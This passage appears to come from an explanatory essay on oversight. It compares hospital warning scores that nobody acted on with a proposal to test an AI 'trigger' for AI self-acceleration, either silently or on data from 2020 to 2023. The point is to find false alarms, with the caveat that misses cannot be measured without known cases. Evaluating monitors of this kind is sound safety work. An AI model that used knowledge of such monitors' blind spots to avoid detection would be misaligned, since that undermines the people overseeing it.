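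Researchers could also study alerts at Portsmouth and Birmingham that nobody was acting on. Both hospitals recorded the signs but used other thresholds or another score to call for help, so treatment prompted by the studied alerts didn't prevent most of the outcomes they were meant to predict. An agency could likewise run an AI trigger without acting on its warnings, or apply it to old data. Any warning based on data from 2020 to 2023, before AI gave researchers much help, would almost certainly be a false alarm. Before officials had to respond to real warnings, such a test could show that an override was set too low. It couldn't measure how often the trigger missed self-acceleration, because that requires known cases.
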